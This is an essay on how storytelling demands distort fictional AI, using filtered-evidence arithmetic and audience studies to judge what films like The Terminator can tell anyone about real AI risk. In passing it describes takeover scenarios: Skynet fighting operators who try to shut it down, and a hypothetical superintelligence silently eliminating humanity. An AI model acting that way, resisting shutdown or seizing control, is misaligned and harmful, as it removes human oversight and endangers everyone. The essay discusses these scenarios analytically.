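# How the needs of storytelling shape fictional AI, and what that does to its value as evidence

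## What does it mean to say that stories about AI are filtered evidence?

*The Terminator* tends to come up early in conversations about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the 1984 film and its sequels, a military computer network called Skynet becomes self-aware and sets out to exterminate humanity, and the survivors fight its robots. In March 2021 the journalist Matt Yglesias played a clip from the second film to fellow journalist Kelsey Piper on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked whether the danger was real. Piper answered that the risk from AI does not look much like *Terminator*, and that such films had damaged work on the risk by making it sound ridiculous. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the exchange and thinks the honest answer was simply yes.

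Both replies accept the film as a starting point, but critics since the early 2000s have questioned whether it belongs in the discussion at all. Nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. People have only films and novels about one, and the makers of those works chose the events mostly for their use to a story. The critics therefore treat fiction as filtered evidence, which is evidence that someone or something has selected before it reaches you, so that its weight depends on how it was selected. For example, an estate agent's photographs of a house may all be accurate, but a buyer who knows how agents pick them will still want to see the cellar. Yudkowsky (2007) warns in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* that selection does not make evidence worthless, and how much weight remains has to be worked out using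 probability. In stories, the selection is the storytelling filter, by which writers and studios pick events and characters because they serve a plot and consider likelihood second, if they consider it at all.

### Where the critique comes from

The best-known early statement of this idea is a paragraph in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently cripple its prospects. If people get their sense of which futures are realistic from television, films and novels, Bostrom argued, they will overrate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because those scenarios feel familiar. He called this good-story bias, and illustrated it by asking when the reader had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. Such an ending may be much more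 probable than one in which human heroes drive off an invasion of robot warriors, but it would not be much fun to watch. He added that correcting for the bias might raise one's estimate of the total risk.

People who cite the paper easily confuse the storytelling filter, which affects what writers and studios produce, with good-story bias, which is an error in the audience's thinking. Viewers who discounted every film correctly would show no bias, however strong the filter. Whether real viewers do so is an empirical question that Bostrom left open by writing "suppose". He cited no study of film audiences and called the psychology of risk perception a messy field.

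Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and errors of reasoning, turned the point into a rule of argument. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, a wiki entry by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a 2003 talk by Yudkowsky. It defines the fallacy as drawing real-world conclusions from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction". Yudkowsky discussed it more fully in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published in October 2007, where he reports that when he introduces the subject of advanced AI, the first thing he hears, more than half the time, is a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

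Yudkowsky worried about fictional evidence, which is invented events that people use in an argument as though they were observed cases. People can do this without believing the story. Those who had seen the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date on which Skynet wakes, but they would say "didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" as if the film had added a case to the historical record. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this. Someone had cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, a man with advanced brain-computer hardware who did not seem all that powerful, as a sign that Vinge expected little from such devices. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the abilities of someone who did not exist. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character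 that way, for reasons that might or might not include Vinge's own best forecast.

A novel is evidence of its author's choices, whereas an estate agent's photograph at least records a real wall. If authors chose events purely by how likely they thought them, reading a novel would be as good as asking the novelist for a forecast. But they also choose events to suit the plot, so a reader has to guess how much a choice reflects what the author thought likely, and the text seldom helps.

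Yudkowsky's second complaint is that stories don't give probabilities, which is a problem even when an author tries hard to be realistic. He parodies a story that does give them, in which the hero creeps through an alien spacecraft holding a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. A character may be ignorant, but the author has to choose one definite object for the character to hold, and settle every other detail too, down to the earrings. An author could give the odds in an afterword, but not in the scene itself.

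### What a plot needs

Critics describe the requirements of drama differently, but four recur: conflict, motives that an audience can follow, an antagonist (the character or force that opposes the main character) who can lose, and human characters whose choices matter. An invented premise shows how many possible outcomes each requirement rules out. In it, a shipping company hands its fleet to a superintelligence and instructs it to reduce delays.

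Suppose a company buys an AI system and its delays fall by half. Competitors then buy the same product, and customers move on to other complaints. Or suppose insurers refuse to cover the system and the company goes back to its old software. A forecaster would have to take both outcomes seriously. A screenwriter can do very little with either, because neither involves a lasting struggle between people. The screenwriter therefore rules them out for lack of conflict, before considering how AI works.

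When an AI in a story goes wrong, the audience has to understand why. Bostrom gives an example of a failure with no feeling behind it, in which someone asks a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Similarly, a system that manages shipping might come to favour some pattern in the port logs that usually accompanies short delays, and begin rebuilding harbours to get more of that pattern. Audiences don't know what it would be like to want that. Fear of being switched off and resentment at a life of servitude are far easier to write, so a writer under deadline will choose one of those motives instead.

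Storytelling also filters out plots that end too quickly. Suppose the shipping AI works out that the people able to countermand its orders are the largest remaining cause of delay, prepares in silence, and kills everyone on Earth in a single night. Muehlhauser, in *Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of an online book about advanced AI, argues that a fight makes a better story if either side could plausibly win, and that there is no interesting story in which humans suddenly lose. He adds that *The Lord of the Rings* would have sold fewer copies if Frodo had dropped the ring into the volcano from the back of a giant eagle. Even skluug, who defends the *Terminator* comparison, grants that there would be no film if the humans did not stand a chance. The writer must therefore make the shipping AI announce itself, make demands, and leave a weak point that a person can reach.

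A fourth group of plots fails because no single person decides the outcome, and an audience needs somebody to follow. In one, the system gains control of world trade over twenty years through several thousand contracts, each of which a sensible official signs on a normal working day. In another, a standards committee notices the fault and four hundred engineers in eleven countries install the fix. Stories instead give the decisive role to someone like the dismissed engineer whose warnings the board ignored, and who now has to get aboard the flagship.

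The remaining continuation has an AI that resents its work, seizes the fleet and loses to one brave employee. This could happen, and nothing in the exercise makes it less likely than it was at the start. But the other six continuations dropped out for reasons unrelated to their probability, so this one would have reached the screen whether it was the most or the least likely of the seven.

A good writer can resist some of these requirements. Bostrom notes a bias towards happy endings in fiction about the end of the world and names two exceptions, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in both of which nuclear war dooms humanity. Both give up the winnable fight and rely more on their characters. The film follows generals and politicians quarrelling in a war room, and the novel follows Australians deciding how to spend their last months while the fallout drifts south.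 Neither work shows the sudden, unwitnessed extinction that Bostrom was asking about.

### The same thesis from the study of film

Isabella Hermann, who studies science fiction, reached a similar view from the films themselves. She published a short warning, *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (2020), and a longer argument, *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (2021). Hermann argues that storytellers use certain types of AI, such as humanoid robots or almighty systems, because they want to tell dramatic stories, rather than telling dramatic stories because AI is an exciting technology. On her account, popular films mostly follow one of two storylines, in which either a machine with a body tries to become more human or a computer system yearns to rule humanity. AI suits both because a writer can adjust it completely to the part, whether enemy, victim or hero. She quotes the director Willi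 Kubica, who told a panel in 2019 that AI as a learning character is "the perfect thing to have for a story", since a character ought to learn something along the way.

*Ex Machina* (2015) is her clearest case. A young programmer, Caleb, tests a robot called Ava, falls in love with her, and is deceived. The story needs the audience to understand that Ava is a machine and then, like Caleb, forget it. The film-makers therefore made Ava sleek, attractive and vulnerable, and cast a human actress. Because they made these choices to make Caleb's story work, Ava is weak evidence of what engineers are likely to build.

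Hermann also argues that a story is often not a forecast at all, whereas Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat it as a poor one. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can stand for organisations that cannot admit their own faults and blame human error instead. Read that way, HAL is poor evidence about computers.

Selection continues after the stories are written. In a representative survey in 2019, the German Informatics Society asked Germans which AIs in science fiction were the best known and most influential. The leaders were the Terminator, R2-D2, the talking car KITT, the android Data, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from *I, Robot*. Hermann observes that all of them have human form or human traits, or else superhuman powers or consciousness. She lists other kinds, including the service robots of *Interstellar* and the digital pets in a novella by Ted Chiang, but these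 are not the ones people bring up when they talk about AI. Her own argument has a similar limit. She deliberately chose internationally successful films, so it is stronger for blockbusters than for novels.

### Distorted compared with what?

All this gives reason to expect distortions, meaning systematic gaps between how often stories show something and how likely it is on evidence independent of stories. Finding a distortion requires a measure of that likelihood as well as a count of stories. Muehlhauser describes a 1978 experiment in which Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people which causes of death were more common. The subjects thought that accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that homicide was more common than suicide. In fact, disease killed sixteen times as many people as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as homicide. The researchers knew these answers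 were wrong because they could compare them with records of actual deaths.

A count of this sort is also possible for some older science fiction. The critic Gary Westfahl has proposed going through the genre's past predictions about our era and working out which habits of thought made most of them wildly inaccurate. He attributes the famous successes, such as Jules Verne's submarine, to the law of averages, since there were thousands of predictions. But there is no record of real superintelligences to compare with the fictional ones, so anyone who says that films distort future AI is comparing the films with something else, and should say what that is.

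Hermann compares the stories with existing technology. She thinks the real risks come from governments and companies using AI to score, nudge and surveil people, and that stories about conscious machines distract from these risks. Her standard has the great advantage that it can be checked, but it goes out of date. She quotes a 2018 British House of Lords committee, which complained that popular culture led people to picture AI as a humanoid robot or at least a "highly intelligent, disembodied voice able to assist seamlessly with a range of tasks". The committee called such images light-years from reality. In 2026 the voice is an everyday product, though not always a seamless one, so that image has become realistic even though the films have not changed. Comparing stories with present systems also cannot show how systems with much greater capabilities would behave.

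Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser judge fictional AI against arguments about future systems. Muehlhauser reasons that, for most goals an AI could have, people are both a possible obstacle and a source of useful atoms, so a superintelligence would remove them as fast as possible and would not expose a weakness to a band of heroes. By that standard, *The Terminator* understates the danger. But the comparison is only as good as the reasoning, and a reader who expects a slow loss of control, or expects developers to succeed in giving AI decent goals, will find a different distortion in the same film. The comparison also depends on describing the film accurately. Piper spoke of robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity", and critics often describe *The Terminator* this way. skluug went back to the dialogue and found that Skynet does not act from hatred. It sees people as a threat and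 fights back when its operators try to shut it down.

The remaining yardstick is the range of possibilities. Yudkowsky recalls journalists asking whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if those were the only choices. He objects that starting from a film makes it harder to consider the many designs an AI could have. A critic can make this complaint without knowing which outcome is likely, and needs to know only that many are possible and that stories concentrate on a few. This modest claim is easier to defend than the others, but it cannot show which way anyone's estimate is off, since the outcomes that stories favor might include the right one.

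Whether a criticism of fictional AI is fair can depend on what the fiction is compared with. A common criticism is that fictional AIs are too human. This is plainly fair if they are compared with AlphaGo, the Go program that Hermann contrasts with HAL. It is less fair if they are compared with the chatbots of 2026, which learned from an enormous quantity of human writing and converse much like people. The criticism becomes serious again if, as some argue, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, though its force then depends on how well training on human writing shapes what such a system would pursue.

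## How far should a story change an estimate about AI?

A standard way to weigh an observation, such as a film about a war with machines, is to ask how many times more likely someone is to see it if the hypothesis is true than if it is false (Spencer Greenberg and Travis M., *How to sort evidence from B.S.*). The answer is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds on the hypothesis, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, which means that the observation is not evidence.

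The difficulty with filtered evidence is identifying what was observed. According to *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, the observation is always that a source with a particular way of selecting facts chose to report this one, not just the fact itself.

### Coins, urns and a game-show host

In an example from Yudkowsky, a coin lands heads either two times in three or one time in three, with both equally likely at the start. A friend who never lies flips it ten times and says that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Davis (2019), in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, shows that this same true report supports different conclusions depending on how the friend chose which flips to mention. If the friend would have reported those three flips however they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads. The odds become 8 to 1, and the probability that it favors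 heads rises from 50% to 89%. But if the friend mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and that probability falls to 6%.

A storyteller is more like a friend who needs three heads for an anecdote and uses any three that turned up. From the anecdote, we learn only that the ten flips included at least three heads. This happens more than 99% of the time with the heads-leaning coin and about 70% of the time with the other, so the ratio is about 1.4 and the probability rises only to 59%. If the friend had a hundred flips to choose from, either coin would almost always provide three heads, and the anecdote would be almost no evidence of which coin was used.

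Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, proved a general version of this and tested the theory on 414 students in New York. One student saw the colour of an urn and some lettered balls from it, then chose a few of the balls to show another student, hoping to persuade them that the urn was red. The first student could not fake a ball. Balls marked A made up 45% of a red urn and 10% of a yellow one. In theory, if the number of balls shown stays fixed while the number to choose from grows, the second student's guess is eventually unrelated to the urn's colour.

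Real receivers became more sceptical when the sender had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough. When they saw a single A that was the only ball drawn, they put the chance of red at 82% on average, and when the sender had picked it out of fifty they put it at 64%. Across the games in which senders could show one ball, moving from one available ball to fifty lowered guesses by about 17 points, while the senders' actual behaviour justified a drop of about 26. These students knew exactly how many balls the sender could choose from. A cinema audience doesn't know how many possibilities a screenwriter chose from, and the screenwriter can also invent what the film shows.

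Selection matters even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone, as in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks door 1 of three, one of which hides a car. The host opens door 3, reveals a goat and offers a switch to door 2. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Fallis and Lewis recommend asking how likely the host's action was under each hypothesis. In the usual version, the host knows where the car is and must open a losing door that the contestant did not pick. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3, but if it is behind door 1, he would have opened door 3 only half the time. So door 2 is twice as likely to hide the car, and the contestant should switch.

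If the host instead opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, his action would be equally likely in both cases, and switching would make no difference. Yudkowsky adds a host who opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the winner, so switching always loses. The contestant sees the same goat every time, so the right decision depends on what they know about how the host chooses. Someone watching a film about AI similarly has to estimate how screenwriters choose what to show.

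### Ten films about a war

Let H be the hypothesis that a hostile AI would fight openly and leave people time to respond. Suppose a viewer initially gives H a probability of 10%, and writers choose an open war for 80% of films about hostile AI. Both numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

If writers choose the war only because it makes a good film, they will choose it 80% of the time whether or not H is true. The ratio is 80 divided by 80, or 1, so the estimate stays at 10% no matter how many such films are made.

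A viewer who forgets about the filter might treat each film as an independent report from an informed witness, with a war counting 2 to 1 in favour of H and no war counting 2 to 1 against. This viewer starts with odds of 1 to 9 on H and sees ten films, eight of them with a war. Eight doublings and two halvings multiply the odds by 64, to about 7 to 1, or 88%. The viewer is now fairly sure of H without having learned anything about AI.

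Writers may not be completely indifferent to the truth, since some are presumably influenced by what they read about the subject. Suppose they choose open war 80% of the time if H is true and 75% of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio for one war film is then about 1.07, which raises the estimate from 10% to 10.6%.

| What the viewer assumes about writers | Chance of a war film if H is true | Chance of a war film if H is false | Estimate after one war film | Estimate after one film without a war |
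|---|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore likelihood | 80% | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| They are slightly informed | 80% | 75% | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| They are 2-to-1 witnesses | 67% | 33% | 18% | 5% |

If writers are slightly informed, a film that breaks the convention moves the estimate about three times as far as one that follows it. Most writers would choose the war anyway, so one more film with a war is weak evidence of what its writer believes. A writer who leaves the war out loses something useful to the story, and may have had a reason for doing so. Myers (1998) similarly argues, in *When biased advice is a good thing*, that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. In the theory that Farina and colleagues tested, unfavourable signals also become more informative as senders disclose them less often.

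But the reason has to be connected with the truth. A director who drops the war because audiences are tired of wars, or because the money ran out, gives the viewer no evidence about H. In the table's first row, where writers ignore likelihood, neither the unconventional film nor the conventional one is evidence about H.

The changes in the second row also average to zero. War films are more common and each raises the estimate a little, while the rarer films without a war each lower it by more. *Calibrate Your Ad Response*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, applies this to car advertisements. Anyone who expects an advertisement to make them value the car more is biased, because they should already have made the adjustment. Similarly, a viewer who expects the next AI film to make an open war seem more likely, whatever happens in it, is already making a mistake.

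So far each film has counted separately, which gives the films too much weight. If eight writers independently chose a war, and all were slightly informed, their films would together raise the estimate from 10% to about 16%. But if one writer made the choice and the other seven copied that film because it had made money, they would have copied it whatever it showed. Their films would add nothing, and the estimate would stay at 10.6%, where it was after the first film. Davis makes a related point about biased reporters. People can allow for a single biased reporter because her reports differ from everyone else's, but when all reporters select under the same pressure, their agreement is no reassurance, even if each is trying to be honest. Writers who work for the same few studios and grew up on the same films are closer to this second case, though hardly any are pure copyists. The right number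 of films to count is somewhere between one and eight, and narrowing it down would take some film history.

### One path among very many

This arithmetic treats a film as an answer to a yes-or-no question, and it leaves aside Yudkowsky's complaint, in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, that stories don't give probabilities. Suppose a careful novelist thinks an open war is 45% likely and divides the remaining 55% among a dozen other outcomes. The novelist will write about a war, but would write about the same war if it seemed 95% likely, so the reader can't tell which probability the novelist had in mind.

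The story also has to follow that one outcome in detail, and every added detail makes the whole less probable. If a plot has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given those before it, all ten will happen about 11% of the time. People tend to feel that added detail makes a story more probable. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, describes a 1982 experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that a suspension would follow. The second group gave systematically higher probabilities, although its scenario was only one way a suspension could happen. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

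Viewers of a well-made film get two hours of reasons to believe its plot. People who defend the film as a guide to AI can fairly say that nobody expects the exact plot, only something of that general kind. But this gives up the details, which did much to make the film convincing, so the general claim needs arguments of its own.

Yudkowsky's other argument is about how a possibility comes up for discussion. He measures the evidence needed to single one out in bits, each of which doubles the odds. In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in capsules, and he calls the idea that AI will do this a 100-bit proposition, roughly one possibility among 2 to the power of 100. It would take about 98 bits of evidence to make it a serious candidate, with odds of around 1 to 4. Five more bits would raise the odds to 8 to 1 in favor. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to single out the possibility,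 and a conversation that opens with "will it be like *The Matrix*?" starts without that evidence. It also raises some questions, such as who would win, and leaves out others, such as how the outcome depends on the way people build the first systems.

The figure of 100 bits is only an illustration, and the argument is weaker for less specific propositions. An AI takeover, meaning an outcome in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, is much less specific than the capsules, which are a very specific detail. People have also argued for a takeover on grounds unrelated to film. Writers don't pick at random from 2 to the power of 100 possibilities, either. They have probably given at least some thought to any scenario they considered worth writing down.

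Still, the argument exposes a gap in the worked example, which began with H already under discussion at 10%. If H was included because of films, and a less dramatic outcome was left out because no film had shown it, updating on H would not add the missing outcome, because likelihood ratios only adjust the probabilities of outcomes already listed.

### What a story can still contribute

The ratio for an ordinary film about AI should be close to 1, though there is no good reason to insist that it is exactly 1. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) points out that making a convincing case is hard, and usually harder for a false claim than a true one. A convincing case from a paid advocate is therefore some evidence, because it shows that convincing arguments exist. This seems right about arguments, but it applies to fiction only where falsehood makes a story harder to tell.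 A courtroom drama that gets the law badly wrong will annoy the lawyers in the audience, and perhaps some others. But *The Terminator* relies on time travel, which did it no harm, and its viewers have never met a superintelligence, so they wouldn't notice if the film misrepresented one.

A story is a better reason to change an estimate when its author has thought hard about the subject. A commenter on Gyrodiot's *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020) sees no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, as long as people don't mix up what it refers to. A novel such as Vinge's is evidence of the author's opinion, to the extent that the plot allows the author to express it.

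Suppose a novelist has a 90% chance of sincerely forecasting open war if H is true, and a 30% chance if H is false. Someone who gives H a 10% probability, then asks the novelist directly and hears a forecast of war, could move to 25%. But suppose the novelist follows the forecast in only a quarter of plot decisions, and otherwise picks war 80% of the time because the book needs it. The chance of a war in the novel is then 82.5% if H is true and 67.5% if it is false, so a reader who finds one can move from 10% only to about 12%. If the novelist has published an essay or given an interview on the question, it is better to read that. Both updates also assume that the novelist has enough expertise to justify the 3-to-1 ratio between 90% and 30%, which a gift for writing novels does not establish.

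Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, argues that stories can give insight even though they give little evidence, and credits Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* with several insights that proved influential in later life. One main form of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given more than a negligible probability from the start. A perfect reasoner would not need such insights, having already considered every hypothesis, but real people have considered very few, so a novel can introduce them to a new one.

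This is the same mechanism that worried Yudkowsky, but with a more hopeful view of its effects. *Terminator 2* gave a commenter under Wei Dai's post an early idea of an agent that simply pursues its goal efficiently. The example was the T-1000, a robot assassin sent to kill a boy, though the commenter noted that a real one would have killed him as soon as it had a clear line of sight. This commenter kept the abstract idea without treating the chase as realistic. Learning from fiction does not always go so well. Another commenter had found *1984* amazingly useful, but decided years later that it had caused too much paranoia.

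In one exchange, someone pointed out that most people would never have met certain ideas about the future if they had waited for serious studies. Another person objected that in a sane world serious analysis would introduce those ideas, by asking what could happen instead of which setting would make an entertaining story, and the first agreed about the ideal. Both can be right. Where somebody got a hypothesis does not settle how likely it is, and they can still ask whether the reasons for it would hold up if the film did not exist. For example, a viewer might notice that Skynet fights back when its operators try to shut it down, and then work out that a machine can pursue most goals more easily while it is switched on. That reasoning is open to challenge, but only by arguments about goals and machines.

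People can also misuse the idea of a filter to dismiss any unwelcome argument, and *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against this. Yudkowsky imagines someone selling a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman mentions only the signs that it does, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who is hearing one side for the first time should be very careful. But a buyer who already knows the best arguments against buying has no reason to assume that the salesman is hiding more of them, and the blue stamp is still evidence.

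People usually misuse fiction about AI by objecting that an argument sounds like a film. If writers show open wars equally often whether or not H is true, resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against H. Bostrom advised people who suspect a good-story bias to lower their credence in dramatic hypotheses and raise it in boring ones. That is good advice for the viewer at 88%, who should return to 10%, but it gives a viewer already at 10% no reason to go lower. Someone who drops from 10% to 2% because the idea sounds like *The Terminator* is also using the film as evidence, as though writers were five times as likely to show an open war if a real AI would never fight one.

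## Do people take their beliefs about AI from stories?

A viewer who treats ten films as ten separate pieces of evidence about AI will be badly wrong about it, but real audiences may never treat films that way. Whether they show Bostrom's good-story bias depends on what beliefs they take from the films they watch.

A story can affect its audience in at least three ways, which people tend to confuse. It can make someone believe a claim, for example that a hostile AI would fight an open war. It can make a scenario easy to bring to mind, whether or not the person thinks it likely. It can also pass on its framing, meaning which questions seem important. Someone who believes nothing in *The Terminator* may still assume that the important question about AI is who would win a war between humans and machines.

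### What comes to mind

Films clearly give people pictures of AI going wrong. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest aged 19 to 23, none of whom was studying science or engineering. They held half the interviews in 2021–22, before ChatGPT appeared, and half in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, then a very good one, regardless of how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

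Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them. About a third used a title as shorthand. One described a bad future by saying only "Like the Matrix!" Another had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it. The students found good futures harder to describe. They mentioned better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes, and hardly ever named a film. One said that bad futures appear in more stories because a world where everyone is happy offers less drama.

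Films had much less influence on what the students said they expected. Only two called science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they tended to place its catastrophes 100 to 200 years in the future. A few had reacted against its gloom and become more hopeful about AI. The later group relied less on films than the earlier one, since many had used ChatGPT or something like it. This experience showed some of them that the films exaggerated, while others wondered what might follow if a machine could already converse so fluently.

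These interviews are good evidence that people can picture a scenario vividly without expecting it to happen. They are weaker evidence that films are the reason, because Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of people who grew up without films, and disaster might be easier to describe than contentment regardless of what people watch.

News coverage also repeats the images. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on these risks "had a Terminator in it".

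Making a danger vivid does not always change opinions, either. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tested personalised what-if stories that people wrote with an AI's help, about risks connected with satellites and with science funding. The stories made the risks feel close, but they changed attitudes less reliably. For the same increase in felt closeness, the accompanying difference in attitudes was about one and a half times as large for satellites as for science funding, which had received some 30 times as much news coverage. Perhaps this is because stories have more influence where people have not yet made up their minds. If so, a film about AI had a better chance of changing minds in 1984 than it has in 2026, when many viewers have their own experience of the technology.

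### What people believe

In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues looked for a link between films and beliefs about AI in the United States. They began with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from films and games including *Terminator 2* and *Her*. Only one participant thought a doomsday like the one in *The Terminator* was realistic, and that person expected it to happen differently, with an AI burning the world by accident while trying to optimise some product.

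The researchers used these discussions to write a survey, which 1,222 US residents answered in spring 2020. The sample roughly matched the census on age, education and gender. When respondents ticked the things that AI can do, 624 chose replacing human jobs and only 228 chose taking over the world. Entertainment was a source of information about AI for 560 people, and the news was for 572. But those 560 were no more likely than the rest to think that AI could take over the world.

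Nader and colleagues found differences between people who thought entertainment media showed AI realistically and people who did not. Among those with a definite view, 42% of the first group said they could form an emotional relationship with an AI, against 15% of the second. The gap was much smaller for expecting AI to take over the world, at 24% against 19%. The paper reports a p-value of 0.005 for this gap, which would mean that chance alone would produce one at least as large in 1 sample in 200. However, the counts printed beside it give a p-value of about 0.19, or roughly 1 sample in 5. The survey is therefore poor evidence that people who think entertainment media show AI realistically are more likely to expect a takeover.

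A survey like this can miss people who picked up a belief from a story and forgot where they got it. Psychologists test for this by planting falsehoods in fiction. In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Appel and Richter randomly assigned 81 people in Cologne to read either a 19-page story about a fake kidnapping or an unrelated story. The characters in the kidnapping story discuss 16 general topics and make false claims about half of them, such as that exercise weakens the heart and lungs. Everyone then rated how much they agreed with statements about these topics on a nine-point scale.

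On topics where the story was false, readers tested immediately were 0.34 points further from the truth than the control group, and readers tested two weeks later were 0.61 points further. Whether the story was true or false on a topic accounted for 7% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the immediate ratings and 28% in the later ones. Appel and Richter suspect that people remember the claim but forget that it came from fiction, though they did not test this.

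Other experiments had similar results. In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013), 28 American students read a version of the same story and then judged whether statements were true. They made twice as many mistakes on topics where the story had been false as on topics where it had been true. The facts were well known, since a separate group of students had picked the correct statement about 92% of the time. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) describes experiments in which readers repeated false facts from short stories and became more likely to believe they had known them beforehand.

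Warning people about errors in stories does little to stop them from believing those errors. *Learning errors from fiction* (Marsh and Fazio, 2006) reports that such warnings did not reduce readers' reliance on the stories. Rapp and colleagues reduced it more by having readers correct the errors as they read, but few people do this when watching a film.

It is unclear how far this applies to films about AI. The false claims in the kidnapping story were asides in an ordinary university setting, whereas a war with robots is the plot of its film, and the audience knows it is invented. In *Amazing Stories*, Horton, Rapp and colleagues (2014) found that readers used less misinformation from unrealistic stories than from realistic ones. The same may be true of films. *Leave the world(view) behind, but keep the words* (2026) reports that people were no more inclined to believe in conspiracies after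 watching a film than before it. Earlier researchers also found no effect from an episode of *The X-Files*, but did find one from *JFK*, which is about a real assassination.

If these results apply to films about AI, such a film is more likely to mislead people through its incidental details than through its robot war. A viewer who dismisses time travel as fantasy may not question a scene in which an engineer stops a dangerous program by cutting the power to one building.

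Vivid cases can also distort people's sense of what usually happens. Appel and Richter cite a 1994 study by Gibson and Zillmann, who compared how people were influenced by accurate figures on the consequences of carjackings and by descriptions of individual incidents. The descriptions distorted people's beliefs more after a week than at first.

### Which questions people ask

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using films to scare the public. Both sides assume that associating the weapons with films affects public opinion. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this assumption in a 2018 survey experiment, which they summarise on the website Good Authority.

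They questioned a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and varied whether the questions used the phrase "killer robots". Half the sample were asked which popular science fiction films and series on a list they had seen before they gave their views on the weapons, and the other half were asked afterwards. Neither the phrase nor the early reminder of science fiction made a significant difference overall.

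People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if they were asked about films first. Young and Carpenter found this only among the most devoted viewers. The effect of question order is more interesting because the researchers controlled it, but a result confined to a small subgroup is more likely to be a fluke. When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill.

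Fiction may have more influence on what people think is a justified response to a problem. In three experiments reported in Jones and Paris's *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. But the stories did not reduce people's trust in politics or their sense that they could affect it, so a questionnaire that measured only trust would have missed the change.

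Stories might also draw attention to some dangers and away from others. In the Texas survey, 54% of those who thought entertainment media portrayed AI realistically said that AI could replace human jobs, compared with 69% of those who thought the portrayals unrealistic. The students in Vicsek and Pinter's study said a lot about AI uprisings a century away but, before ChatGPT, much less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. We would expect both patterns if films influenced which dangers people think about, but neither study can show that they do.

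Politicians borrow from films and television too. In 2020, the New York Police Department acquired a Boston Dynamics robot dog that reminded many residents of "Metalhead", an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which similar machines hunt people. Nader and colleagues, citing a report in *The New York Times*, write that City Council members quickly pointed out the resemblance when they denounced the robot's use. The police cancelled the contract in April 2021. The episode gave critics a familiar image, but they may have opposed the robot anyway, so the case does not show that *Black Mirror* changed any councillor's mind.

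### The fear or the film?

Much of this evidence does not establish that stories cause people's beliefs about AI. People who already fear AI may choose films in which it is dangerous, and people who follow technology closely may both watch more science fiction and hold stronger opinions about weapons. The Texas survey's question about realism is especially hard to interpret, because anyone who already thinks they could love a machine has a reason to find *Her* realistic. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, based on American surveys from 2024 and 2025, also leaves the question of whether media exposure causes people's views of AI to future research.

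Asking people directly whether stories shaped their beliefs does not solve the problem, because they have no way of knowing what they would have believed without the stories. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026) describes a survey of 151 students at the Central University of Jammu in India, in which 67.5% called science fiction films a primary influence on their views of AI. Some may have been right, but they could not tell, and neither could the Budapest students who denied any influence and then talked about science fiction.

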